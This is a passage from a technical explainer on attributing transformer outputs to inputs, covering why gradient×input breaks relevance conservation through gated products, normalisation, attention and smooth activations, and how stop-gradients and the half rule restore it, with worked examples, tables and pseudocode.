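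Gradient×input can rank inputs incorrectly when they affect the output through different paths. For f = 3a + 2b² at a = b = 1, a contributes 3 to the output of 5 and b contributes 2, but their gradient×input scores are 3 and 4, so b appears to matter more. The sign can also be wrong. For f = 3x − 2x² at x = 1, the output is 1 but the derivative is 3 − 4 = −1, so gradient×input gives x a negative score even though x raised the output above zero.

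The distortion grows with depth. Suppose, for simplicity, that a network has 32 blocks with gated MLPs and every path has the same true share. At each block, a path can go around the MLP or through it, and each option should have weight 1, for a total of 2. Gradient×input gives going through a weight of 2, for a total of 3. Over 32 blocks, the sum of the scores is too large by a factor of 1.5 to the power 32, or about 430,000. The average path, weighted by its share, should pass through 16 of the MLPs, but with gradient×input's weights it passes through about 21. In a real network, the paths have very different shares, many of which cancel, so the total may be off by far less, but gradient×input still tends to overweight paths through many MLPs.

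### The half rule

The half rule corrects the doubling at the product itself. It gives each factor of a product half of the product's relevance.

To see that this restores the sum, let y = uv be a product somewhere in the network. Its relevance is R(y) = y · ∂f/∂y. Under ordinary backpropagation, the relevance that u receives through this product is

R(u) = u · v · ∂f/∂y = R(y)

and v receives R(y) by the same calculation. The half rule multiplies the derivatives that reach u and v by ½, so

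R(u) + R(v) = ½R(y) + ½R(y) = R(y)

The product now has a conservation ratio of 1. The projections that compute g and u are linear, so if they have no biases, they pass this relevance to the MLP's input without changing the total. The gated MLP's 2h(x) becomes h(x). If the network's other components also conserve relevance, the input scores sum to the output.

In the two-block example, halving the derivative of each square turns 2.2 into 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and 2 into 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Their product is 2.4, the same as the output. The correction has to happen at every product, not once at the end, because a path through one block must be halved once and a path through both must be halved twice. The four terms then become 1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, which are the true shares in the table.

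Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, implement the rule by treating half of the product as a constant. In PyTorch this takes one line:

`y = 0.5 * (u * v) + 0.5 * (u * v).detach()`

In the forward pass, the two halves add up to uv, so the model's output stays the same. In the backward pass, the detached half has no derivative, and the other half gives ½v for u and ½u for v. Gradient×input therefore assigns ½uv to each activation, for a total of uv. Mehri and colleagues get the same gradients with an operation that returns one function's value in the forward pass and uses another function's derivative in the backward pass. The first function is uv, and the second is ½uv.

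For a single product uv, the rule and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both give each factor a score of ½uv. In a deep network with residual connections, where the degree varies across paths, the two methods can give different scores.

### Any weights that sum to one

Equal halves are only one way to restore the sum. Mehri and colleagues prove that if both factors conserve relevance, with their biases included, then any two real numbers a and b with a + b = 1 will do. For f = p · q, they replace the derivative by

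a · q · ∂p/∂xᵢ + b · p · ∂q/∂xᵢ

and weight the derivatives with respect to the biases in the same way. Multiplying by the inputs and biases and adding up gives a · qp + b · pq = (a + b) · f, which equals f. Ordinary backpropagation has a = b = 1, which is where the factor of two comes from.

For the single neuron above, with h = 3s, let a be the weight on the derivative through g and b the weight on the derivative through u. The scores are in multiples of s.

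| a | b | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14 | −8 | 6 |
| ½ | ½ | 7 | −4 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 12 | −9 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −8 | 11 | 3 |

Every row except the one for ordinary backpropagation has the correct sum, but the individual scores differ widely. The score of x₂ ranges from −9 to 11, and both scores in the last row have the opposite sign from those under the half rule. Conservation therefore doesn't determine the weights, and preferring one split over another needs a separate argument.

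The theorem's condition that both factors conserve relevance also matters in practice. If the scores of p sum to c₁ · p and those of q to c₂ · q, the weighted scores sum to (a · c₁ + b · c₂) · f. With equal halves, a gate branch whose scores are 30% too large makes the product's total 15% too large. The half rule removes only the doubling caused by the multiplication, so a gated MLP also needs the stop-gradient on σ(g).

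If a is 0, the value of c₁ no longer matters. Mehri and colleagues state as a separate theorem that holding p constant restores the sum whenever q conserves relevance, whatever kind of function p is. In code, p is held constant with a stop-gradient. Arras and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a product of a gate and a signal: gradient×input with the gate detached gives all the relevance to the signal. Mehri and colleagues prefer to scale both branches, which keeps information from each, and use a stop-gradient where one branch fails to conserve relevance. For gated MLPs, they scale each branch by one half.

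The weights extend to products of more than two factors and must again sum to 1. In these terms, the treatment of the gated MLP's three factors gives σ(g) a weight of 0 and g and u a weight of ½ each.

### From LSTM gates to gated MLPs

The half rule is older than its use in transformers. Researchers needed a rule for products when they extended LRP to the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence one element at a time and maintains a memory. Its gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other activations to control how much information enters, stays in and leaves the memory. The original LRP rules covered only weighted sums, so they did not apply to the product of a gate and a signal.

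Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compare four rules for such a product, all of which are cases of a + b = 1:

| Rule | Weight on the gate z_g | Weight on the signal z_s |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional | z_g / (z_g + z_s) | z_s / (z_g + z_s) |
| Absolute | \|z_g\| / (\|z_g\| + \|z_s\|) | \|z_s\| / (\|z_g\| + \|z_s\|) |
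| Half | ½ | ½ |

Arras, Osman and colleagues credit the equal split to Arjona-Medina and colleagues, whose *RUDDER* (2018) is a reinforcement learning method that redistributes delayed rewards to earlier steps. Ancona and colleagues had used ordinary backpropagation through the products when they included recurrent networks in a comparison of attribution methods. Arras, Osman and colleagues argue that this violates conservation, which the equal split preserves, and that the comparison's results for LRP on recurrent networks are therefore inconclusive.

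The proportional rule's weights have the correct sum, but they can become very large when the factors nearly cancel. If the factors are 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1 and the weights are 30 and −29. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, had to add a stabilising term of 0.2 to this rule's denominator, although 0.001 was enough elsewhere. The half rule avoids this problem because it has no denominator, but in their tests on ordinary LSTMs it ranked words hardly better than chance.

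Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later chose the half rule for Mamba, which processes a sequence by updating a running state instead of using attention. Each Mamba block multiplies the output of this computation by a gate that depends on the same input, much as a gated MLP multiplies its two projections. Once stop-gradients have made both branches linear, the product is quadratic in the input, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues derive what they call a "spurious doubling" of relevance. They considered detaching the gate instead, but preferred the half rule because it better preserves the gradient's direction. In the single-neuron example, the half rule shrinks the gradient from (7s, −8s) to (3.5s, −4s), which points the same way, whereas detaching g changes it to (6s, −9s).

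Their experiments also give some evidence that the doubling affects rankings in trained networks. They removed input features in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the gap between the two curves of the model's logit. A larger gap means a better ranking. With all their corrections, the gap was 1.978 on film reviews and 4.715 on ImageNet photographs. Without the half rule, it fell to 1.721 and 4.022. This test uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by the same factor would not change the result. Leaving out the correction for the state computation had a larger effect, reducing the gap to 0.577 and 0.144.

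Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) brought the half rule into research on transformer circuits in *RelP*, using the same one-line implementation for multiplicative gates. Of the model families they tested, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 need the rule because their MLPs are gated, while GPT-2 and Pythia have ordinary MLPs and don't need it. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method concurrently, applied it to individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1. Attention also multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, but these methods apply a stop-gradient to the attention weights instead of halving the relevance.

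## What do normalisation, attention and smooth activations do to the sum?

A product of two activations always doubles the relevance. Among the other nonlinear parts of a transformer, normalisation removes almost all of the relevance, attention can add or remove some, and a smooth activation function can reverse its sign.

The component test based on Euler's theorem applies to normalisation, attention and smooth activations. If a component's inputs are multiplied by a, the conservation ratio for each output yⱼ is the derivative of yⱼ with respect to a at a = 1, divided by yⱼ. Everything below assumes ordinary backpropagation, without stop-gradients, unless stated otherwise.

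### Normalisation

RMSNorm's divisor is √(ε + m), where m is the mean of the squared coordinates. Multiplying the vector by a multiplies m by a², so the normalised coordinates become

yᵢ(a) = a · xᵢ / √(ε + a² · m)

If ε were 0, the a would cancel and the output would not change at all. RMSNorm would then be homogeneous of degree zero, and by Euler's theorem the scores at its input would sum to zero. With a positive ε, the derivative at a = 1 is

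xᵢ / (ε + m)^(1/2) − xᵢ · m / (ε + m)^(3/2) = yᵢ · ε / (ε + m)

The ratio ε/(ε + m) is the same for every coordinate, so it is also the ratio for the whole layer.

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, which is a linear step and conserves relevance. It then does what RMSNorm does, with the variance in place of m:

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var/(ε + Var)) · Σᵢ R(yᵢ) = ε/(ε + Var) · Σᵢ R(yᵢ)

This is one of the two propositions that Ali and colleagues prove about transformers. With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, the ratio is about 0.00001, so if the relevance at the layer's output totals 10, only about 0.0001 arrives at its input. Ali and colleagues call this a "relevance collapse". Conservation would hold approximately only if ε were much larger than the variance, but then the layer would hardly normalise anything. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) treats the divisor as a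 constant in the backward pass to avoid such a collapse.

Gradient×input scores can sum to zero without being small individually. For example, RMSNorm with ε = 0 divides the vector (1, 7) by 5, the square root of its mean square, and returns 0.2 and 1.4. If the output f is their sum, 1.6, its derivatives with respect to the inputs are 0.168 and −0.024, which give scores of 0.168 and −0.168. The second coordinate supplies 1.4 of the 1.6, yet its score is negative. Raising it increases its own numerator but also increases the divisor shared by both coordinates, and the larger divisor lowers f slightly more than the larger numerator raises it.

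Mehri and colleagues prove a more general result for quotients. If p and q both conserve relevance, biases included, the scores of p/q sum to zero, because the numerator contributes p/q and the denominator contributes −p/q. The scores of the product pq sum to 2pq, twice its value.

The derivatives are still correct. Scaling a normalisation layer's input vector doesn't change the layer's output, and the zero sum correctly reflects this, but the terms in the sum are not shares of the output.

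Integrated gradients can also miss most of the total when computed numerically, although in theory its scores add up to it. With a zero baseline, a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, a normalisation layer's output reaches 95% of its final value within the first 1% of the path from baseline to input, because the layer rescales even very short vectors to nearly standard size. Software that evaluates the gradient at 50 evenly spaced points, starting 2% of the way along, recovers only about 3% of the total. Mehri and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of points, the computed total approaches zero as ε does.

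### One block with normalisation in front

Pre-norm transformers have a normalisation layer before each block and another before the logits. The residual connection bypasses each block and its normalisation layer, so relevance can still reach the embeddings, but the total relevance there has no fixed relation to the logit.

Consider a model with a single attention block and ε = 0. Let e be the last token's embedding, b the block's output at that position, and r = e + b the final residual stream. The model normalises r and computes the logit f from the result. Scaling r leaves the logit unchanged, so with g as the gradient of f with respect to r,

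r · g = e · g + b · g = 0

The relevance over the final residual stream therefore sums to zero, whether the logit is 2 or 200.

The term b · g is the relevance of the block's output, and e · g is what the embedding receives through the residual connection. The embedding also feeds the block, but only after normalisation, so the relevance that returns along that route sums to zero. That leaves

R(e) = e · g = −b · g = −R(b)

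The embedding's total is the negative of the block output's total. Suppose r is the vector (1, 7) from before, so the logit is 1.6 in both examples below. If e = (2, 4) and b = (−1, 3), the embedding's total is 0.24 and the block's is −0.24. If e = (0, 5) and b = (1, 2), the embedding's total is −0.12 and the block's is 0.12.

The earlier tokens fare worse. They can affect the last position only through the block, which reads their normalised vectors. Rescaling one of these embeddings changes nothing, so each earlier token gets a score of exactly zero, even if the model copied its answer from that token. (Its individual coordinates can have nonzero scores, but they cancel.)

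In a deeper model, an earlier token's later vectors mix its embedding with block outputs, so rescaling the embedding has an effect and the token's score is generally not zero. Repeating the argument from the last block to the first shows that the total over the embeddings is minus the sum of the relevances of all the block outputs. This still doesn't relate the total to the logit.

### Attention

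Attention has no normalising divisor that acts on the whole vector, but its weights depend on the same token vectors that they average. For one position, leaving out the value projection because it is linear, the output is

y = Σₖ Aₖ xₖ

where the weights Aₖ are the softmax of the attention logits ℓₖ, the query-key dot products divided by a constant. If the query and key projections have no biases, multiplying all the token vectors by a multiplies each attention logit by a².

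Two things then change in y: the vectors xₖ grow in proportion to a, and the weights shift. The growth of the vectors contributes y to the derivative at a = 1, as it would in a linear layer. For the weights, each logit changes at the rate 2ℓₖ. Softmax responds only to differences between logits, so a weight rises if its logit grows faster than the weighted average:

dAₖ/da = 2Aₖ · (ℓₖ − ℓ̄), where ℓ̄ = Σₖ Aₖ ℓₖ

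Adding the two effects gives

y + 2 · Σₖ Aₖ (ℓₖ − ℓ̄) xₖ = y + 2 · Cov(ℓ, x)

The covariance treats the attention weights as probabilities. It measures whether positions with higher attention logits also have larger values in each coordinate of x. Multiplying by the derivative of f with respect to y, and adding up over all output positions q, gives the other proposition of Ali and colleagues:

total at the inputs = Σ_q R(y_q) + 2 · Σ_q Cov_q(ℓ, x) · ∂f/∂y_q

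The covariance result is stated under the assumption that the attention logits and the token vectors both average to zero under the attention weights, but this assumption appears to be unnecessary. The general equation in the paper's appendix has two extra terms, E[ℓ · (x − x̄)] for the keys and E[(ℓ − ℓ̄) · x] for the queries, where E and the bars denote averages under the attention weights. Multiplying out either term gives E[ℓx] − ℓ̄x̄, which is the covariance whatever the averages are. Dropping the assumption matters because the weighted average of the token vectors is the attention output. If it were zero, every R(y_q) would also be zero, and there would be no relevance at the output to conserve.

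To illustrate the size of the error, suppose two positions have one-number token vectors x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, with attention weights of ¼ and ¾. The output is 1.75. The weights are in the ratio 1 to 3, so the attention logits differ by ln 3, about 1.10, and the covariance is ¼ · ¾ · 1.10 · 1, or about 0.21. With f = y, the scores sum to 1.75 + 0.41 = 2.16, which is 1.24 times the output. If the weights are swapped, the output is 1.25 and the covariance is −0.21, so the scores sum to 0.84, or 0.67 times the output.

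The covariance is zero when all the attention logits are equal, and it approaches zero when one position has nearly all the weight. With two positions, the extra term in y is largest when one position has 82% of the weight, where it is about 0.45 times the difference between the two token vectors.

Attention has no ratio that depends on the attention head alone. With real token vectors, the covariance is a vector that can point in a different direction from y, and the rest of the network determines how much each direction matters. If f depends on the direction of the covariance but hardly on that of y, the error can be large even when R(y) is small.

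### SiLU and GELU

Smooth activation functions act on one number at a time, so their ratios are easy to calculate. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) notes that ReLU, SiLU and GELU can all be written as z · G(z), where the gate G rises from 0 for very negative z to 1 for very positive z. ReLU's gate is a step function, SiLU's is the sigmoid σ(z), and GELU's is Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

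The derivative of z · G(z) is G(z) + z · G′(z). Multiplying by z and dividing by the function's value gives the ratio

1 + z · G′(z) / G(z)

For positive z, ReLU's gate is flat, so the ratio is 1. (For negative z, both the output and the score are 0.) The sigmoid's derivative is σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), so SiLU's ratio is

1 + z · (1 − σ(z))

Mehri and colleagues work through the case z = 1, where SiLU's output is 0.731 but its input gets a score of 0.928, a ratio of 1.27. For GELU, *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) gives the derivative as Φ(z) + z · φ(z), where φ is the normal density, so the ratio of GELU's input score to its output is 1 + z · φ(z)/Φ(z).

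| z | SiLU ratio | GELU ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.76 | −3.75 |
| −1 | 0.27 | −0.53 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.01 |

For positive inputs, gradient×input overstates the output of SiLU by at most about 28% and of GELU by at most about 29%. The error shrinks for large inputs because both functions approach ReLU there.

For negative inputs the ratio falls below 1 and eventually changes sign, because neither function rises steadily. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28. The derivative there is zero, so the input gets no relevance even though the output is not zero. Further left, the curve climbs back towards zero. At z = −2 the output is −0.24 and the derivative is −0.09, so with f equal to the output, the input's score is −2 · (−0.09)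 = 0.18, which is positive even though the output is negative. GELU's score and output also have opposite signs to the left of its minimum, near z = −0.75.

The ratios for very negative inputs overstate how badly conservation fails. SiLU's is −3.97 at z = −5, but its output there is only −0.03, so the absolute error is a better measure. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues derive this error as z² · σ′(z), multiplied by the derivative of f with respect to the activation's output. The factor z² · σ′(z) is the same for z and −z, peaks at about 0.44 when z is near ±2.4, and approaches zero for inputs far from zero. Srinivas and Fleuret's method would assign the negative of the error to an implicit bias, the intercept of the curve's tangent.

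Neither function has a degree, because the ratio varies with z. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) proves the stronger result that scaling GELU's input by any constant other than 1 never has the same effect as multiplying its output by a constant.

### Gated neurons

For a gated neuron, SiLU(z) · u, where z is the gate input (called g earlier), the ratios of the two factors add up. Without a bias, u has a ratio of 1, so the neuron's ratio is

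[1 + z · (1 − σ(z))] + 1 = 2 + z · (1 − σ(z))

Rezaei Jafari et al. and Arora et al. derive the factor of two for gated products by holding the sigmoid constant. Under ordinary backpropagation, the factor is between 2 and 2.28 for positive z and falls steadily as z decreases below zero. It is 0.24 at z = −2 and becomes negative below about −2.22.

At z = −1.28 the ratio is exactly 1, but only by coincidence. SiLU is at its minimum there, so the gate branch gets no relevance and u gets all of it.

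An MLP's overall ratio can lie far outside the range of its neurons' ratios. Suppose one neuron has a relevance of 3 and a gate input of 1, and another has a relevance of −2 and a gate input of −2. Their relevances sum to 1. Their ratios are 2.27 and 0.24, so the inputs receive 3 · 2.27 = 6.81 from the first neuron and −2 · 0.24 = −0.48 from the second. The total is 6.33, which is also the MLP's ratio. It is this large because the two relevances partly cancel at the output, and the unequal ratios reduce that cancellation at the inputs.

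### The ratios side by side

In a pre-norm model, normalisation hides the errors of the other components. Relevance passes backward through a block and then through the normalisation layer that precedes it, which reduces the total to almost zero regardless of what the block did. Correcting the attention or the MLP alone would therefore not make the scores sum to the logit.

Correcting normalisation alone would expose the remaining errors. If we hold every normalisation divisor constant in the earlier example, where e = (2, 4), b = (−1, 3) and the logit is 1.6, the embedding contributes 1.2 to the logit through the residual connection and the block contributes 0.4. If the block is a gated MLP with a ratio of 2, gradient×input counts its 0.4 twice, so the embedding's scores sum to 2.0 instead of 1.6.

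The table lists each component's degree of homogeneity and its conservation ratio under ordinary backpropagation. "None" means the component is not homogeneous of any degree.

| Component | Degree | Conservation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer without a bias | 1 | 1 |
| Residual addition | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1 | 1 |
| Product of two activations | 2 | 2 |
| RMSNorm | 0 if ε = 0, otherwise none | ε / (ε + mean square) |
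| LayerNorm, before its learned scale and bias | 0 if ε = 0, otherwise none | ε / (ε + Var) |
| Attention | None | 1 + 2 · Σ_q Cov_q(ℓ, x) · ∂f/∂y_q / Σ_q R(y_q) |
| SiLU | None | 1 + z · (1 − σ(z)) |
| GELU | None | 1 + z · φ(z) / Φ(z) |
| Gated neuron with SiLU | None | 2 + z · (1 − σ(z)) |

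## How is the backward pass changed so that the sum is restored?

Normalisation, smooth activation functions, gated products and attention each break conservation differently, but the same kind of repair works for all four. It leaves each component's output in the forward pass unchanged and changes only the derivative that backpropagation uses for that component.

### The full procedure

In the pseudocode below, const(v) applies a stop-gradient to v.

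```
RMSNorm(x)    = scale * x / const(sqrt(eps + mean(x^2)))
LayerNorm(x)  = scale * (x - mean(x)) / const(sqrt(eps + var(x))) + bias
SiLU(z)       = z * const(sigmoid(z))
GELU(z)       = z * const(Phi(z))
product(a, u) = 0.5 * a * u + 0.5 * const(a * u)
attention(q)  = sum over k of const(A[q,k]) * value[k]

x = input embeddings
f = logit of the chosen token, computed with the definitions above
g = derivative of f with respect to x, by backpropagation
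for each token t:
    R[t] = sum over coordinates i of x[t,i] * g[t,i]
```

The procedure takes one forward and one backward pass, like ordinary gradient×input. Ali and colleagues note that it is typically a little faster, because backpropagation can skip the frozen parts.

Some attention code never returns the weights A, which makes them hard to detach. Detaching the queries and keys has the same effect, because the weights depend only on them.

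In models that add a position vector to each token's embedding, Ali and colleagues use the sum of the two as x. If x held only the token embeddings, the position vectors would account for part of the logit, and the token scores would not add up to the full logit.

### Why each component now has a ratio of 1

When its divisor is held constant, RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number, so it is a linear layer without a bias and its conservation ratio is 1. LayerNorm becomes linear in the same way. Ali and colleagues write it as αCx, where C is the matrix that subtracts the mean and α is one over the constant divisor.

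Attention with constant weights is a weighted sum of the value vectors, so it is linear too. In the earlier example, two positions had the one-number vectors 1 and 2 and the attention weights ¼ and ¾. Their scores are now 0.25 and 1.5, which sum to the output of 1.75, whereas under ordinary backpropagation they summed to 2.16.

SiLU becomes a constant times z, so the score of its input always equals its output. Both are 0.731 at z = 1 and −0.24 at z = −2, where the ordinary derivative gave the input a positive score of 0.18. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* writes the multiplier as g(z)/z for any activation function g. This form needs a special case at z = 0, unlike the sigmoid multiplier for SiLU and the Φ multiplier for GELU. It also suits only functions that pass through the origin. For others, such as a plain sigmoid, g(z)/z grows without limit as z approaches zero,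 and the individual scores further back can too.

The half rule gives a product a ratio of 1, as derived earlier. Linear layers without biases and residual additions already have a ratio of 1, so they need no change.

### Proof for the whole network

Let a component turn a vector x into a vector y, and let J be the matrix of derivatives that the changed backward pass uses for it. Then Jx = y for every component above, except that Jx = y − b for a layer that adds a bias b. For a product of a and u, for example, J contains ½u and ½a, so Jx = ½ua + ½au = au.

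Let h be the derivative of f with respect to y. Backpropagation computes the derivative with respect to x as Jᵀh, so the total relevance at the component's inputs is

x · (Jᵀh) = (Jx) · h = y · h − b · h

The term y · h is the total relevance at the outputs, and b · h is the bias's gradient×input score. The component therefore passes on all the relevance it receives except the part assigned to its bias.

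Now start at the logit. Its derivative with respect to itself is 1, so its relevance is f. Move backward one component at a time, each time replacing the relevance of the component's outputs with the relevance of its inputs. If an activation feeds several components, backpropagation adds up the derivatives from all of them, so the activation's relevance is complete once all of them have had their turn. The total changes only when a bias takes its part. When only the embeddings are left,

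f = Σ R(x) + Σ b · ∂f/∂b

where the derivatives are those of the changed backward pass. This has the same form as Srinivas and Fleuret's decomposition for ReLU networks, but it now holds for a transformer.

The equations that Arora and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 have no biases, so its token scores should sum to the logit up to rounding error. If a model has biases, the same backward pass can be used to compute their scores. Biases in the query and key projections get no relevance, because they affect only the frozen attention weights.

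The proof also covers inner layers. In a model without biases, the relevance of the whole residual stream, summed over all token positions, equals the logit at every depth. The relevance of the neurons in a single MLP layer generally does not sum to the logit, because some relevance bypasses them through the residual connection.

### A worked example

The effect of each change is easiest to follow in a network with two inputs. The network normalises them using RMSNorm with ε = 0, applies SiLU to the first normalised coordinate to get the gate, and multiplies the gate by the second normalised coordinate.

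At x = (3, 4), the mean square is 12.5 and the divisor is 3.536, so the normalised coordinates are 0.849 and 1.131. The sigmoid of 0.849 is 0.700, so the output is 0.849 · 0.700 · 1.131 = 0.672. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Backward pass | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients | 0.298 | −0.298 | 0 |
| Normalisation divisor constant | 0.843 | 0.672 | 1.515 |
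| SiLU multiplier constant | 0.672 | 0.672 | 1.344 |
| Half rule on the product | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.672 |

Ordinary gradients give a sum of zero because doubling both inputs leaves the output unchanged. Freezing the divisor leaves the gated neuron's error, which makes the scores sum to 2 + z · (1 − σ(z)) times the output, or 2.25 times at z = 0.849. This sum is further from the output of 0.672 than zero is, so a partial correction can be worse than none. Freezing the SiLU multiplier as well removes the 0.25, and the half rule removes the doubling, so the scores sum to the output.

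The changes cannot substitute for one another. With the half rule and a constant divisor, but with SiLU differentiated as usual, the sum is 0.758, about 13% too large. With the half rule and a constant SiLU multiplier, but with the normalisation layer differentiated as usual, the sum is still zero.

### What the replacement model leaves out

Holding the divisor at 3.536 and the sigmoid at 0.700 turns the example into a much simpler function:

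0.700 · (x₁ / 3.536) · (x₂ / 3.536) = 0.056 · x₁ · x₂

This is the replacement model for the input (3, 4), before the half rule also freezes half of the product. On other inputs, its output can differ from the original network's.

| Input | Original network | Replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| (4, 4) | 0.731 | 0.896 |
| (3, 5) | 0.595 | 0.840 |
| (6, 8) | 0.672 | 2.689 |

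Raising x₂ from 4 to 5 lowers the original network's output. The divisor rises from 3.54 to 4.12, which shrinks the gate, and the smaller gate lowers the output by more than the larger x₂ raises it. In the replacement model the divisor is fixed, so the output rises.

Ordinary gradients predict this change well. The derivative with respect to x₂ is −0.298/4, or about −0.074, and the actual change is −0.077. The corrected score of x₂ is positive, so using it to predict the effect of increasing x₂ would give the wrong direction. The score is a share of the 0.672, calculated with the divisor and the sigmoid fixed at their values for this input, so it doesn't include how x₁ and x₂ determine those values.

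In a transformer, the frozen quantities include every attention weight. A token may matter mainly because it made a later position attend to some other token, but it gets no relevance for that effect when the weights are treated as constants. Ali and colleagues state that the tokens on the query side of an attention head receive no relevance through the head's weights.

Each prompt also has its own replacement model, with its own divisors, sigmoids and attention weights. When researchers average scores over a dataset, they combine derivatives from a different network for each prompt. They therefore need to test the scores on the original model, where Arora and colleagues run their final evaluations.

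### LRP's basic rule as gradient×input

LRP's basic rule for a linear layer, zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢ wᵢⱼ + bⱼ, gives each input a share of zⱼ's relevance in proportion to its term in the sum:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢ wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · R(zⱼ)

This is the layer-wise relevance equation for gradient×input in a linear layer, where the derivative of zⱼ with respect to xᵢ is the weight wᵢⱼ. Both methods also start with a relevance of f at the logit, so they give the same scores through any stack of linear layers.

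LRP and gradient×input on the replacement model also agree for the other components. Ali and colleagues apply the basic rule to attention, using the frozen attention weights as wᵢⱼ, and to LayerNorm, using the entries of αC. For a product, halving the derivatives gives each factor half of the relevance, as in the half rule. With these rules, the two methods are the same calculation, except that the LRP form divides by zⱼ and is undefined where zⱼ is zero.

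Because of this equivalence, someone who wants LRP scores for a transformer can add a few stop-gradients to the model's code and leave the rest to automatic differentiation.

### The ε and γ rules

LRP has other rules for linear layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest the ε-rule for sparser, less noisy scores and the γ-rule for emphasising positive contributions over negative ones, but their RelP experiments use only the basic rule.

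The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ xᵢ wᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · R(zⱼ)

For a positive zⱼ, and without a bias, the inputs receive the fraction zⱼ/(zⱼ + ε) of its relevance, and the rest disappears. If ε is 0.1, a zⱼ of 10 keeps 99% of its relevance, but a zⱼ of 0.1 keeps only half. The rule mainly weakens units whose terms nearly cancel, which are the ones whose shares can become very large. (For a negative zⱼ, implementations usually subtract ε instead, so that the denominator stays away from zero.)

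The γ-rule increases the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ. With w⁺ equal to w for positive weights and 0 for the others,

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ xᵢ (wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / [Σₖ xₖ (wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺)] · R(zⱼ)

The shares still sum to 1, so without biases the rule conserves relevance. For 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (2, 1), where the output is 4, the rules give these scores:

| Rule | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
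| Basic | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| ε = 1 | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| γ = 1 | 4.8 | −0.8 | 4 |

As γ grows, the scores approach 4 and 0, and the evidence against the output vanishes from the explanation.

Both rules differ from gradient×input on the replacement model. The ε-rule shrinks the relevance each unit passes back by a factor that depends on zⱼ, and the γ-rule uses different weights from the forward pass. The γ-rule also assumes non-negative inputs, such as ReLU outputs. Residual stream coordinates can be negative, and a positive weight on a negative coordinate makes a negative contribution, which the rule then enlarges.

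### Four gradient-based implementations

Published methods differ in which parts they freeze. All four methods in the table treat the normalisation divisor as a constant. The last column follows from the conservation ratios derived earlier and ignores biases.

| Method | Activation function | Gated product | Attention | Where conservation can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Ordinary derivative | Ordinary derivative | Weights constant | Smooth activations, gated products |
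| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (RelP experiments) | Multiplier constant | Half rule | Ordinary derivative | Attention |
| Arora and colleagues | Multiplier constant | Half rule | Weights constant | Nowhere |
| *Distributed Sparse Interventions* | Multiplier constant | Half rule | Half rule for weights and values | Attention |

RelP's rules for transformers include treating attention weights as constant, but the experiments did not use that rule for any model. The scores from those experiments therefore contain the covariance error of ordinary attention.

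*Distributed Sparse Interventions* describes a method that steers a model by changing the activations of a few neurons, using the modified gradient to choose which neurons to start from. The method halves the derivatives that reach both the attention weights and the values, which lets some relevance flow into the weights. The paper's table of rules has no entry for the softmax. If the softmax and the query-key product keep their ordinary derivatives, every route through the head is halved once, and so is the head's total. In the two-position example, the scores would sum to 1.08 instead of 1.75. A steering method can work without an exact sum, but these gradients would be unsuitable for dividing up a logit.

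RelP and the main experiments of Arora and colleagues also multiply the derivative by the difference between a component's activation on the prompt and its activation on a second prompt, instead of by the activation itself. For the prompt "The parents", the second prompt could be "The parent". This requires a second forward pass, so RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Arora and colleagues also ran integrated gradients, which took 10 backward passes in their setup.

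Scores based on differences need not sum to the difference between the two outputs. In the worked example, the corrected derivatives at (3, 4) are 0.112 and 0.084. Subtracting a second input of (4, 3) gives differences of −1 and 1, so the scores sum to −0.028. The network's output at (4, 3) is 0.726, so the actual difference in output is −0.054. The two are guaranteed to match only when the comparison is with zero. Arora and colleagues use the comparison with zero when they have no second prompt, which is ordinary gradient×input on the replacement model.

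### Edges between neurons

Arora and colleagues also attribute a neuron's activation to earlier neurons. They multiply each earlier neuron's activation by the derivative of the later neuron's activation with respect to it. This requires additional stop-gradients on the MLP layers between the two.

Suppose neuron a has the value 1, neuron b has the value 2 and gets all of it from a, and neuron t adds them to get 3. Without a stop-gradient at b, the score for the edge from a to t includes the route through b, so it is 3. The edge from b to t scores 2, so the edges into t sum to 5. A stop-gradient holds b constant, so the edge from a scores 1 and the total is 3.

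Once the edges are direct, conservation applies to each neuron as it does to the logit. In a model without biases, the edges into a neuron from all earlier neurons and the embeddings sum to its activation. Arora and colleagues divide each edge by the later neuron's activation and multiply it by that neuron's relevance, which gives the part of the logit that flows along the edge.

### Rules for tensor operations

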